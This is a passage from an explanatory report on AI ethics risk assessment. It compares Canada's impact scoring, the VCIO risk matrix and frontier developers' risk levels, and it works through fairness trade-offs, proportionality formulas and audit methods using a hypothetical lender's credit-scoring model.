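A department can also meet the peer review duty by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. In one published assessment, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps organise work on employment insurance claims, the system has 30 risk points and 29 points for safeguards. The safeguards didn't qualify for a deduction, but 30 risk points was low enough for Level I without one.

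The deduction matters more near a boundary between levels. Suppose a Canadian department's loan-scoring model got 90 risk points, which is 53% of the maximum. With 61 points for safeguards, it would just miss the 80% mark and stay at Level III, so a human would have to make the final decision on every loan. With 62 points, the department could deduct 15% from the risk score, lowering it to 76.5 points, or 45%. The model would then be at Level II, where it could refuse people without the safeguard of a human decision.

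The rule also has advantages, because a department can't lower a system's level with a few easy measures or use safeguards to hide a very risky system. A system with the full 169 points would still be at 85% after the deduction, which is Level IV. The safeguards that the directive requires at each level don't lower the level either. A department can change a system's level only by completing a new assessment with updated information.

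A more basic problem is that, because the points are added up, a department with good data and a simple algorithm can offset a large part of a severe impact. Impact accounts for 52 of the 169 points, so a system with the worst possible answer to every impact question, and no points elsewhere, would score 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". This is an extreme case, since no real system would score zero everywhere else. A severity-first rule would avoid the problem. For example, the Secretariat could put any system with more than 40 impact points at Level III or above, whatever its total.

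The instructions create another weakness. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but on the risk questions a department that knows little about its own system gets a lower score than one that has investigated and found a problem. The Secretariat requires a second assessment before the system goes into use, though, and by then the department should know more. Requiring the highest-scoring option for unknown risks would give departments a reason to investigate.

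### The matrix published with VCIO

The AI Ethics Impact Group's risk matrix, which the computer scientists Krafft and Zweig designed in 2019, classifies the setting in which people use a system. It has no axis for likelihood.

The horizontal axis shows the intensity of potential harm. It covers effects on fundamental rights, equality and social justice, the number of people affected, and effects on society as a whole. The vertical axis shows how much people depend on the decision, which varies with three things:

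- **Control:** whether a person meaningfully filters what the system does. Somebody chooses whether to buy a recommended product, whereas nobody intervenes when a machine shuts down a reactor.
- **Switchability:** whether people can use another system or avoid such systems altogether.
- **Redress:** whether they can challenge a decision, and how long a correction takes.

The group illustrates the matrix with one recommendation algorithm in different uses. Choosing clothing advertisements ranks near the bottom on both axes, advertisements for jobs and elections rank higher, and access to medicines or therapies ranks near the top. The software is the same in every case, so the risk class must depend on the use. The group distinguishes five classes and gives rough requirements for each.

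| Class | What the group recommends |
|---|---|
| 0 | No ethics rating. In doubtful cases, someone analyses the system afterwards. The group expects most AI systems to belong here. |
| 1 | An interface through which outsiders can test the system as a black box, and an explanation of its place in the wider decision process. |
| 2 | Full disclosure of the input data to an audience that the regulator chooses, and enough access for authorities to calculate the quality measures themselves. |
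| 3 | Only decisions that humans can understand, with all information open to checks by an expert panel within a reasonable time. |
| 4 | No AI system at all. The group's example is autonomous weapons. |

Minimum grades connect the classes to the group's ethics label. For instance, a regulator could require at least a B for every value in Class 2. Class 3 also includes systems that people don't know about or that can work against their expectations. If a planned system falls into Class 4, its developer has to reduce the potential harm or people's dependence on the system until the system belongs in Class 3.

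For the lender, dependence is the more interesting axis. If refused applicants can try five other lenders with different models, and can have a mistake corrected within a day, their dependence is moderate. If the other lenders then buy the same model, dependence rises and the system may move up a class, even though its code has not changed. This would be hard to detect with either the Canadian points or the ratings for a single lender's mix-ups.

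Omitting the likelihood axis is defensible at this stage because a regulator classifies a use before anyone has built or tested a particular system, so there is no error rate to consider. But it also puts a model that wrongly refuses one applicant in ten in the same class as a model that wrongly refuses one in ten thousand. The regulator has to distinguish them later, through the label's grades or through tests.

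The group gives no numerical boundaries between classes, and it admits that the boundaries are somewhat vague and that the two axes overlap. It wants regulators to set the boundaries, with scientific advice and the participation of people from many fields. Two regulators using the same matrix could therefore put credit scoring in different classes.

### Levels that developers set for themselves

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models also use risk levels, which they mostly define themselves. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* assigns each model a level based partly on how broad its capabilities are and how far it can act without human approval. For a model at level MR4, the company requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the business unit's leader. At MR5, an independent committee must approve the assessment. NVIDIA gives its own AI ethics committee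 as an example, so the approval may not be independent of the company, even if it is independent of the product team.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

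More precise numbers wouldn't help by themselves. Suppose a developer rates each hazard from 1 to 4 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the ratings into a score from 1 to 64. A rare catastrophe and a frequent but trivial annoyance, both hard to detect, would each score 16 (4 × 1 × 4 and 1 × 4 × 4). Krisper criticises a similar use of detection ratings in failure modes and effects analysis, the engineering method that Raji and colleagues adapted for ethics. Easier detection lowers the score but doesn't make the hazard less severe. Even if the developer corrected the formula, outsiders would still need to know which score the developer refuses to exceed, and why.

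Stelling and colleagues want companies to state their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity, and to set thresholds in pairs, so that when a measure of danger reaches a certain value, a measure of protection must reach a matching one. If it can't, they want the company to pause. Without a stated tolerance, they argue, a company sets the acceptable risk implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't tell whether its standards have slipped. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which would allow all of them to lower their standards together.

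### When the remaining risk is acceptable

The AI Act leaves a similar gap. Article 9(5) requires the residual risk to be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the high-risk system as a whole, but does not give a figure. Both tests make sense because small risks add up. If the lender accepted ten independent hazards, each with a 1% chance of causing harm this year, the chance of at least one causing harm would be almost 10%. The provider makes the first judgement on both tests.

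Mantelero considers the acceptable-risk standard a deliberate choice in favour of innovation. He writes that lawmakers often tolerate some side effects of a young technology in return for its future benefits, as they did in the early industrial revolution. He doesn't find this surprising in a law that is mainly about product safety, but he thinks that as a result the Act gives too little attention to fundamental rights.

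Outright bans limit that tolerance. If a practice is on the list in Article 5 and no exception applies, the provider can't argue that its safeguards have made the remaining risk small. The same is true of Class 4 in the VCIO matrix. Such a ban will sometimes stop a harmless use, but nobody has to trust a probability estimate from the company that wants to sell the system. This matters most for rare and severe harms, because a clean test record is weak evidence that they won't happen.

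For uses that are not banned, Mantelero's view that mitigation should make a violation of rights less likely, rather than less severe, is hard to apply with his own scales. They count the effort needed to overcome a harm as part of its severity, so a lender that corrects wrongful refusals within a day would lower its severity rating. The lender should get some credit for this, because a quick correction may let the applicant keep her job, but that credit could lead it to stop trying to prevent wrongful refusals. It could avoid this by recording the two kinds of safeguard separately and limiting the number of wrongful refusals, however quickly it corrects them.

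Somebody still has to choose that limit. Suppose address matching has cut the lender's mix-ups from two a year to one every five years. A further check would prevent the rest for €5,000 a year, or €25,000 per wrongful refusal prevented. The lender might well call the remaining risk acceptable, but an applicant who could lose her job over a mix-up might not, and she has no say if the lender decides alone.

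The schemes give different bodies the power to set risk levels. In Canada, the Treasury Board's Secretariat sets the score ranges, and the most sensitive systems need the Board's approval. The AI Ethics Impact Group would leave the classes to regulators. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an association of AI companies called the Frontier Model Forum, describes acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit as a matter for "inclusive public discourse". The Forum's members meanwhile use their own thresholds.

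A regulator is better placed than the lender to set the limit, because it doesn't pay for the extra check and can hear from applicants as well as lenders. Until a regulator sets one, a supervisor could require the lender to write down how many wrongful refusals a year it will accept, and to do so before it finds out what preventing them would cost.

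## Trade-offs between principles

A lender that reduces one harm often increases another. For example, if it reads bank statements, it may refuse fewer reliable borrowers, but it also learns more about applicants' private lives. People call almost any such choice a trade-off, but the word covers three different situations, and a method that suits one can be useless for another.

### Three kinds of conflict

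In a logical conflict, two requirements contradict each other, so no system can meet both. In a practical conflict, a system could meet both, but not with the data, software or budget the team has now. In a conflict of interests, the requirements may be compatible, but some people gain from the system and others lose.

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a bank that wants to recognise customers by their voice. If the bank replaces an older statistical model with a neural network, accuracy rises by 5%, but the results become harder to explain. If it adds pictures of customers' faces, accuracy rises by 10%, but customers lose some privacy. A better design could ease both problems. The team might find a neural network whose results it can explain, or compare faces on the customer's own phone so that the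 bank never receives the picture.

Teams can mistake a conflict between people's interests for a practical problem. Sanderson and colleagues note that making a system fairer can considerably reduce its accuracy, and therefore profit. If a lender accepted this trade-off, it would lose profit and some applicants would gain loans, so somebody has to decide how much profit the lender should give up. The lender might overlook that decision if it describes the trade-off as "fairness versus accuracy", which sounds like a problem for its engineers.

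*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between rights that are logically incompatible and rights that are compatible in one use of a system but conflict in another. For example, privacy and non-discrimination conflict only when a lender needs private data to treat people more equally.

### Why the lender can't equalise every error

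Choosing a fairness indicator, discussed earlier as a question of what to check, also involves a logical conflict. Suppose the lender tries a third version of its model, which flags applicants predicted to default. The lender wants a flag to mean the same in both groups, so it adjusts the model until 60% of the flagged applicants in each group would default. The model misses 30% of the defaulters in each group. As before, 20% of group A and 40% of group B would default.

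| Out of 10,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Would default, and the model flags them (70%) | 1,400 | 2,800 |
| All flagged applicants (60% would default) | 2,333 | 4,667 |
| Would repay, but the model flags them | 933 | 1,867 |
| Would repay | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 12% | 31% |

The lender has equalised two measures, and a third has come out very unequal. A formula shows why:

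FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the share of the group that would default, 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B.
- PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of flagged applicants who would default, here 0.6.
- FNR, the false negative rate or miss rate, is the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag, here 0.3.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers whom the model wrongly flags.

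The model flags a share 1 − FNR of the defaulters. Among the flagged applicants, there are 40 people who would repay for every 60 defaulters, which gives the factor (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing by 1 − p turns the result into a share of the people who would repay. The formula gives 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 0.12, for group A and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.7, or about 0.31, for group B.

When precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups but the default rates differ, the rates of wrongful flags must differ too. The only exceptions are a model that never flags a reliable borrower and one that never catches a defaulter.

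Equal precision and equal error rates are both desirable. With equal precision, a loan officer can take a flag equally seriously whichever group the applicant is in. But a reliable borrower in group B is now more than two and a half times as likely as one in group A to be wrongly flagged. Version 1 of the model had the same error rates in both groups, but 69% of the people it refused in group A would have defaulted, compared with 86% in group B.

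The lender could lower group B's rate of wrongful flags to 12% and keep the precision equal by catching fewer of that group's defaulters. But it would then miss 2,950 of the 4,000 instead of 1,200, and the extra defaults would hurt the borrowers as well as the lender.

Better prediction reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. With a precision of 80% and the same miss rate, the model would wrongly flag 4% of the reliable borrowers in group A and 12% in group B. Default rates can also change. If cheaper loans or debt advice lowered group B's rate to 30%, the third version would wrongly flag 20% of its reliable borrowers instead of 31%. The lender still has to choose a measure, but it can reduce the harm from that choice.

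### Can a good score offset a bad one?

Suppose the lender rates its impact on four rights from 1 (low) to 4 (very high). It scores 4 for non-discrimination and 1 each for data protection, consumer protection and access to a remedy. The average of 1.75 suggests a less than medium impact. A competitor that scores 2 for all four rights would average 2 and appear worse, although it doesn't seriously affect any of them.

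The lender could lower its average further by including rights that its model barely affects. With six more ratings of 1, the average would fall to 1.3. Adding up the ratings has the opposite drawback, because a lender that examined ten rights would get a higher total than one that examined only four.

Mantelero accepts that an assessor could calculate a composite index, but thinks it conflicts with the law, which protects each right separately. In his credit scoring example, a lender that protects applicants' data well can't use this to excuse discrimination against them. His note for the European Commission's research ethics team also rules out averaging. According to Rijo's account of the note, organisations that assess rights as part of a data protection assessment tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms and pay little attention to other rights. A good result on data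 protection can therefore draw attention away from discrimination even if nobody calculates an average.

The arguments for a composite score are mostly practical. A supervisor with 500 assessments and ten inspectors has to choose which assessments to read first. A buyer may want to compare two products, and a company with a limited budget has to decide which system to fix. People who refuse to combine the ratings will still set priorities, perhaps by intuition, which nobody can check. With Canada's summed score, outsiders can at least see how a department reached its result.

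These are good reasons for ranking systems, but they don't require averages. The supervisor could sort the assessments by their worst rating and use the number of other high ratings to break ties. The lender with a 4 would then come before the competitor with four 2s. Using numbers isn't the problem either. In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues present FRIAct, a method that combines a questionnaire with ratings of severity and probability but gives each right its own score. They tried it on LoanLens, a credit-scoring system that uses both conventional machine learning and generative AI.

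Mantelero's position allows some trade-offs between rights. An average lets any good result offset any bad one, even if the two are unrelated. The lender doesn't need to discriminate to protect data, so its good data protection is no reason to accept the discrimination. But if it reads bank statements to avoid wrongly refusing applicants, it reduces their privacy to treat them more fairly, and somebody has to judge whether the gain is worth the loss.

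### Balancing after scoring

Mantelero leaves the weighing of benefits against rights until after the assessment. Otherwise, a benefit can influence how a team rates the harm to a right. A team that favours reading bank statements might rate the loss of privacy as medium because it serves a good purpose, and later readers would not know that the team had considered it high.

Lawyers usually make the judgement with a proportionality test. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, use the version by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which has three parts:

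1. **Suitability.** The measure must actually promote the goal that is supposed to justify it.
2. **Necessity.** No other measure would serve the goal equally well and interfere less with the competing right.
3. **Proportionality in the narrow sense.** The greater the damage to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

The necessity part is especially useful for AI systems because it requires the team to compare designs. A lender, for example, should compare its model with the best alternative it could realistically use, because almost any model will seem to have large benefits if the only comparison is with making no loans at all.

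Ferrigno and colleagues also distinguish case-by-case balancing, which settles a single dispute, from definitional balancing, which produces a rule for similar cases. The lender should prefer a rule. If it writes down the conditions under which it may read bank statements, its employees are less likely to treat similar applicants differently.

### Scenarios and a weight formula

Novelli and colleagues combine the proportionality test with the risk scenarios they adapted from climate research. Their method works roughly as follows in the lender example.

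1. **Build the scenario.** The assessor identifies hazards (loan records that underrepresent group B), exposure (applicants and their rights), vulnerability (low income or short contracts) and response (existing safeguards, such as human review).
2. **Look for interactions.** Poor data does more damage if the model is also opaque, because nobody notices the errors. The assessor also considers risks that regulation creates, such as the loss of a useful system through a ban.
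3. **Estimate the risk.** Hazards and safeguards determine the likelihood, while hazards, exposure and vulnerability determine the severity. A matrix with five levels of each then gives one of the AI Act's four risk categories.
4. **Test the category.** The assessor checks whether the rules attached to that category are proportionate.

They concede that someone else might fill in their matrix differently. The fourth step is the most unusual part of the method, because it can change the category that the matrix gave. It uses this formula:

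W = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

I is how much the rules interfere with the value that the system serves, such as access to credit. C is the importance of satisfying the competing value, such as privacy, in this scenario. Wx and Wy are the general weights of the two values. I is 1, 2, 4 or 16 for rules for minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk, respectively. C is 1, 2, 4 or 16 for light, moderate, severe or major importance. Novelli and colleagues suggest that W should be between 1 and 4, because the rules are too soft below 1 and too strict above 4.

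The upper limit is above 1 because Novelli and colleagues drew on a British safety principle, under which a company must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would require a sacrifice "grossly disproportionate" to the improvement. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is an imperfect tool for weighing rights because it expresses all values in one unit, usually a market price.

The worked example is a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, in a scenario where its risk is unacceptable under the matrix, so it would be banned. The tool serves public safety, which has a weight of 4, and the ban's interference with public safety scores 16. The competing principle, criminal culpability, has a weight of 4 and an importance of 4. The result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, so the ban just passes. If either culpability score were 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would be too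 strict.

So the decision depends on a single rating, and the paper has no procedure for choosing it. One of its other illustrations uses an 8, which isn't on the scale. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assign binding numbers to rights in advance, and say that assessors could compare values without numbers. The formula lets critics point to the rating they dispute, but its numbers can make a disputed judgement look like a measurement.

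### From a dominant principle to deliberation

Sanderson and colleagues compare five approaches developers can use to handle trade-offs. The simplest is to pick one dominant principle and give it priority over the others. This takes little effort, but nobody has to examine how the other principles are compromised, so the result may be only ethical lip service.

Another approach allows a team to infringe one principle to reduce a risk and then limit the resulting harm. The team first identifies an unwanted event, such as an impostor getting into a customer's bank account, and estimates how likely it is and how much loss it would cause. It then considers how much it would have to infringe a principle to make the event less likely, which it could do by requiring a picture of the customer's face, for example. Finally, it adds safeguards for the infringed principle, such as stronger security for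 the pictures.

Risk assessment ties the infringement to a specific danger, which is better than a vague appeal to security. But Sanderson and colleagues warn that the risk estimates may be wrong and that safeguards can't always repair the damage. Encryption makes a leak less likely, but the bank still has a picture that the customer may not have wanted to give. With this approach, the design team also considers ethics late, when it may have fewer alternatives.

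The third approach is to draw a diagram that links each possible model and data type to the principles it helps or harms. The bank's choice between voices and faces comes from such a diagram. These diagrams work well early in the design, but become hard to read when a system has many parts. The fourth approach gives each solution a weighted overall score. The organisation chooses the characteristics and their weights. It can include anything from a model's complexity to its egalitarianism, but would need a way to express egalitarianism as a number. Averaging has the same drawback here as it does across rights, because a model's low cost and simplicity could offset a poor score for fairness.

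The fifth approach, which comes from medical ethics, lets a team put one principle before another only if it meets six conditions. These concern the team's reasons, the chance of success, the alternatives, the size of the infringement, the side effects and impartiality. The conditions are demanding but don't determine the result, since developers who want the greatest total benefit may choose differently from those who put the worst-off first.

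Sanderson and colleagues don't expect any one approach to suit every organisation. They recommend looking for conflicts at the start of the design process, setting priorities with one or more of the approaches, and then justifying and documenting the decision.

Z-Inspection, an assessment process that Roberto Zicari and colleagues developed, relies more on discussion. People from several disciplines work through scenarios of the system in use, relate the problems they find to the EU expert group's seven requirements, and discuss the tensions between them. For the lender, such a team might include a statistician, a lawyer and a debt adviser. The debt adviser might know that many people would gladly show their rent payments but not their medical bills, which suggests a design that a formula couldn't produce. The drawback is that a team with different members might reach a different conclusion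 from the same facts.

### Putting rights in order

Logicians have tried to make such decisions easier to check without assigning a weight to every right. Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues (2025) introduced the DLRisk framework in *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act*. It uses a logic of duties and exceptions to order the rights, identify which facts about a use would undermine a right, and detect conflicts between rights. *Foundations for Risk Assessment* explains closely related ideas less formally.

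A scenario "promotes" a right if it helps realise that right and "demotes" it if it prevents this. Suppose a university uses AI to allocate scholarships. Asking for students' consent and storing little data promotes privacy. Using their income data without consent promotes social assistance but demotes privacy. For each scenario, an assessor ranks the rights by preference and adopts the first one that the scenario doesn't demote. The assessor also adopts the rights ranked below it, unless they conflict with it.

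These conclusions are "defeasible", meaning that new information can overturn them. If evidence of bias appears once a system is in use, the original justification may fail, and the organisation would then have to adjust the system or stop using it.

The ordering offers less protection than it seems to. In one example in *Foundations*, a developer uses patients' records without consent to build a system to fight a deadly pandemic. Privacy is first in the order, followed by public health. Because the developer has demoted privacy, the assessor adopts public health instead. The rule doesn't establish whether the developer was allowed to demote privacy.

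Ferrigno and colleagues partly address this with a score. A right in position x on a list of y rights has a weight of y/x. The assessor adds the weight of each adopted right and subtracts the weight of each demoted one. In the pandemic case, public health is second on a list of two and adds 2/2, while privacy is first and subtracts 2/1, for a total of −1. The developer would then look for the set of uses with the highest total.

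But with a sum, respecting some rights can again compensate for demoting another. Suppose a scenario demotes the first of four rights, which is the most important, and respects the other three. The first right subtracts 4, and the others add 2, 1.33 and 1. The total is 0.33, so the scenario improves the score even though it demotes the most important right.

### Two methods applied to the lender

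The third version of the lender's model flags 7,000 applicants a year, including 2,800 reliable borrowers. Suppose that using bank statements would raise its precision from 60% to 80% in both groups without changing the miss rate. The lender could read every applicant's statements, or it could offer flagged applicants a second review that covers only income and rent. Suppose, optimistically, that all of them accept and that the second review works as well as reading everyone's statements.

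| Option | People whose statements the lender reads | Reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statements | 0 | 2,800 | 19 points |
| Everyone's statements | 20,000 | 1,050 | 7 points |
| Second look | 7,000 | 1,050 | 7 points |

Alexy's necessity test eliminates the second option without using any weights, because the lender can get the same benefit while reading the statements of 13,000 fewer people.

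Suppose a regulator uses the formula from Novelli and colleagues to decide whether to ban the practice or apply the high-risk rules. For simplicity, access to credit and privacy have equal general weights, which cancel out.

| Practice | Importance of privacy | Ban (I = 16) | High-risk rules (I = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's statements | Severe (4) | 4: passes | 1: passes |
| Everyone's statements | Major (16) | 1: passes | 0.25: too soft |
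| Second look | Moderate (2) | 8: too strict | 2: passes |

In the second look, for everyone's statements, the regulator may choose either a ban or the high-risk rules if it rates the importance of privacy as "severe", but only a ban if the rating is "major". Changing one word can move a result from one end of the acceptable range to the other, because the step from 4 to 16 on the scale is a factor of four, and so is the whole acceptable range from 1 to 4.

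To apply the ordering method, the lender has to turn these quantities into yes-or-no facts. Suppose it considers non-discrimination demoted if the gap between the groups is more than 10 points, and privacy demoted if it reads statements without free consent. If the lender reads everyone's statements, applicants have to agree to this in order to apply, so their consent isn't free. The second look is voluntary. With two rights, the first in the order gets a weight of 2 and the second gets a weight of 1.

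| Option | Right demoted | Score with non-discrimination first | Score with privacy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statements | Non-discrimination | −1 | 1 |
| Everyone's statements | Privacy | 1 | −1 |
| Second look | Neither | 3 | 3 |

The second look comes out best under both methods, with the formula because the loss of privacy is moderate, and with the ordering method because consent means there is no loss to count. It also comes out best whichever right is ranked first, so the lender and a privacy campaigner could agree on it without settling which right matters more.

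This agreement may not hold, though, because a person who will otherwise be refused a loan may not feel free to say no. If the consent isn't free, the second look also demotes privacy. It then gets the same score as reading everyone's statements, although it affects about a third as many people. The formula can reflect that difference, but only through the regulator's choice of a word, and the ordering method can reflect it only if somebody adds the number of people to the description of the scenario. The necessity test seems more useful than either score for a choice like this one because it compares the actual designs and shows how many people each one affects.

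### Who may decide

Sanderson and colleagues distinguish three levels of decision-making. Governments and industry bodies set principles and standards, organisations set policies, and practitioners apply them to a particular system. Without an organisational policy, the decision about a trade-off often depends on the knowledge and preferences of individual team members. An engineer who chooses a threshold for one group may not realise that the choice settles a dispute about fairness.

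Engineers are well placed to resolve a practical conflict if they can find a design that leaves nobody worse off. They have no special authority to choose between equal precision and equal rates of wrongful flags, because technical knowledge doesn't show which is fairer. In a conflict of interests, the lender is one of the parties, so it shouldn't decide alone how much profit to give up to treat an applicant fairly.

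Novelli and colleagues would give the main choices to public bodies. The European Commission could identify the main risk factors for each area and set the general weights of the principles, perhaps through its AI Office. National authorities would then build the scenarios and apply the test, while the EU's Court of Justice would have the final word. Novelli and colleagues answer the possible objection that enforcement would vary from country to country by arguing that risks depend on context and that supervision by the Commission and the Court would limit the differences.

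They also suggest that companies could use the method themselves to show that a system doesn't pose a significant risk. This is harder to defend because it invites the "risk hacking" that worries Gasiola and colleagues, who also regard the choice of a method for quantifying risk as political. That is another reason not to leave the choice to the companies.

The AI Act gives little guidance on these choices. The ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, finds it unclear how authorities should balance innovation against fundamental rights. It expects that authorities will have to weigh almost every protective measure, except those for privacy, against the free movement of AI systems within the EU. If a regulator chose one fairness measure for all lenders, applicants could also challenge the regulator, not only the lender.

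### What the record must contain

Sanderson and colleagues recommend documenting how a decision meets the six conditions from medical ethics. For the second look, the lender's record might contain these entries:

| Condition | Entry in the lender's record |
|---|---|
| The favoured principle has the stronger justification | The second look prevents 1,750 wrongful flags a year, about two-thirds of them in group B |
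| The plan has a realistic chance of success | Results of a trial, including the number of people who declined |
| No alternative is morally preferable | Reasons for rejecting the other two options and a simple letter from the landlord |
| The infringement is as small as possible | The lender reads only entries about income and rent, and only for flagged applicants |
| The lender minimises the side effects | It deletes the statements after the decision and doesn't count a refusal to share them against anyone |
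| It treats the people affected impartially | Every flagged applicant in both groups gets the same offer |

The record also needs to show the rating for each right before any balancing, so that a reader can see what the lender gave up. Mantelero also wants assessors to record the choices behind their matrices. For the lender, these would include the 10-point limit on the gap between the groups. With a 5-point limit, the second look would also have demoted non-discrimination.

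The lender should name the people who made the decision, say what they stood to gain, and record any objections from applicants or staff. It should also state in advance which findings would reopen the decision. For example, it could commit to a review if more than a fifth of the flagged applicants decline the second look, or if the gap between the groups rises above 10 points again.

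## What makes an ethics assessment auditable

An ethics assessment is auditable if someone who took no part in it can check its claims against evidence. The lender recorded what it decided in its second look and why. An auditor wants to know whether the lender then did what it wrote down.

To be auditable, an ethics assessment has to state its criteria before anyone sees the results and point to evidence that an auditor can access and inspect. The auditor must be independent of the people who produced that evidence. The findings then have to reach someone with the power to act on them, or the audited organization could fail every audit without changing anything.

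The literature supports each of these conditions. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, includes a predefined baseline and operational independence in the meaning of auditing. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, say the procedure must also leave a traceable log. Raji and colleagues want auditors to identify the decision-makers who can respond, because audit results can be ambiguous.

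### A vague requirement and a precise one

Suppose the lender's policy says "Flagged applicants have a fair chance of a second look." A stricter version would read "Each year, the lender offers the second look to at least 98% of flagged applicants in each group, within two working days." The table compares the two versions and the arrangements that might accompany each.

| Condition | Vague version | Precise version |
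|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | "Fair chance" has no threshold or deadline | 98% in each group, two working days |
| Evidence | The policy and the staff's word | A log of every flag, offer and reply, which staff can't edit later |
| Access and independence | The credit team reviews its own work | The internal audit unit, which doesn't report to the credit team, can read any entry |
| Recipient who can act | "Management" | A board committee that must stop automated refusals after a failed audit |

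Suppose the log shows that 2,310 of the 2,333 flagged applicants in group A got the offer on time, as did 4,480 of the 4,667 in group B. Under the vague version, one auditor could correctly report that 97% of the flagged applicants had their chance, and another could correctly report that the lender missed people in group B four times as often as people in group A. Under the precise version, the lender has failed, because it reached only 96% of group B.

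A precise requirement can still be a bad one. The 98% threshold would let the lender miss 93 people in group B every year, and somebody has to justify that number. Raji and colleagues expected that a technical team that learns of unequal performance would ask how close to parity is close enough. Safety engineers usually define a level below which they tolerate a risk. Raji and colleagues thought people could develop similar standards for ethics, though they called it a challenging problem.

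Mökander and colleagues would accept a government body, a contractor, an industry association or a special unit inside a large organisation as an independent auditor, as long as it works outside the regular chain of command. Payment is a harder problem, and Mökander reports one critic's argument that audits commissioned by technology providers aren't independent enough. Another critic points out that a provider's claim that its system has been audited is hard to verify without agreed standards. Mökander and colleagues suggest that auditors and system owners should both lose their licences when a system fails. That would give auditors a reason to be strict, but only where such licences exist.

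An auditor can have full access even if the public doesn't. Mökander and colleagues distinguish a traceable log from full transparency about its contents. Because loan files contain private data, the lender could let the auditor read every entry but publish only the procedure, the two percentages and the committee's response.

### Process, behaviour and effects

An auditor can examine how an organisation works, how its system behaves, or how that system affects people. Mökander and colleagues call the last of these an impact audit. For the system itself, they distinguish functionality audits, which examine the rationale behind decisions, from code audits, which examine the source code.

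| Subject of the audit | Example at the lender | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's process | Does someone compare the two groups every quarter and follow up on the result? | A careful team can still run a model that discriminates |
| The system's behaviour | Does the model treat two applications differently if only the job history differs? | Bad management, and what people do with the model's results |
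| The effects on people | What happened to the applicants whom the model flagged? | Harms that take years to appear, and whether the model caused them |

A process audit can find the source of a problem, such as a dataset that leaves out part of the population, before the system harms anyone. It also requires less access to trade secrets than a code audit. But it relies on documents and interviews, and well-kept records don't show how the model treats people.

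An auditor can often test a model's behaviour without the company's cooperation. Mökander traces this method to social science experiments on discrimination. In one, researchers answered job advertisements with invented CVs, and those with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. The lender's auditor could submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in job history, with one employer listed in the first and four in the second. If the model flagged 300 people with one employer and 420 with four, the job history would explain the extra 120 flags. The test wouldn't show whether people with four employers really default more often, or how many real applicants resemble the invented ones.

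A software tool called SHAP calculates how much each piece of information contributed to a model's score, so it could show that the model never used an applicant's gender. Mökander and colleagues warn that such tools may not reveal whether something else, such as a gap in employment, acted as a stand-in for gender.

Only an audit of effects involves the applicants. Suppose the lender improves its system until the log shows timely offers to 99% of both groups. An auditor then interviews 200 of these applicants and learns that 60 never saw the offer because it went to an app they no longer used. The lender has met its requirement, but those 60 applicants didn't get a second look.

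Causes are harder to establish. If 20 of the 200 lost their jobs within a year, the auditor would need to know how many similar people who got loans also lost theirs. Comparing applicants just below the model's cut-off with those just above it would help, since the two groups should be much alike. But the answer would come after a year, too late to help the people concerned.

Mökander cites a case from the writer Cathy O'Neil that resembles the lender's mix-ups. Vetting software confused a woman with someone who had the same name and postcode and put that person's alleged offence in her file, so she couldn't find work despite a competitive CV. Tests with random inputs would probably miss an error this rare. A process auditor might find it by asking how the software matches records, and an effects auditor might hear about it from the woman. Mökander therefore wants audits to combine these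 approaches.

### The internal audit of Raji and colleagues

Raji and colleagues call their procedure SMACTR, after its five stages. Each stage leaves documents behind.

1. **Scoping.** The product team supplies its requirements and the principles it has to follow. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact. The review should include independent experts and members of marginalised groups.
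2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who worked on the system and what each person contributed. They interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures.
3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the necessary documents exist. These include a datasheet, which describes where the data came from, and a model card, which describes the model's intended use and its performance for different groups.
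4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that matter most. A chart then ranks each ethical risk as high, mid or low.
5. **Reflection.** They update the list of failures, agree on a plan with the engineers and write a report. A design history file, borrowed from the medical device industry, collects all the documents so that somebody can later reconstruct the important decisions.

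The failure analysis runs through the last four stages. At the lender, the list might include "the model treats short contracts as a sign of instability". The interviews and the social impact assessment would show how badly this could hurt people, and tests with paired applications would show whether it happens. The engineers might then remove the number of employers from the model's inputs, and the file would record who approved the change.

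In Raji and colleagues' photo booth example, the datasheet for the training pictures shows a reasonable balance of women and men, but only 22% of the people are older than 46. The company could respond by training on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off until a customer turns it on.

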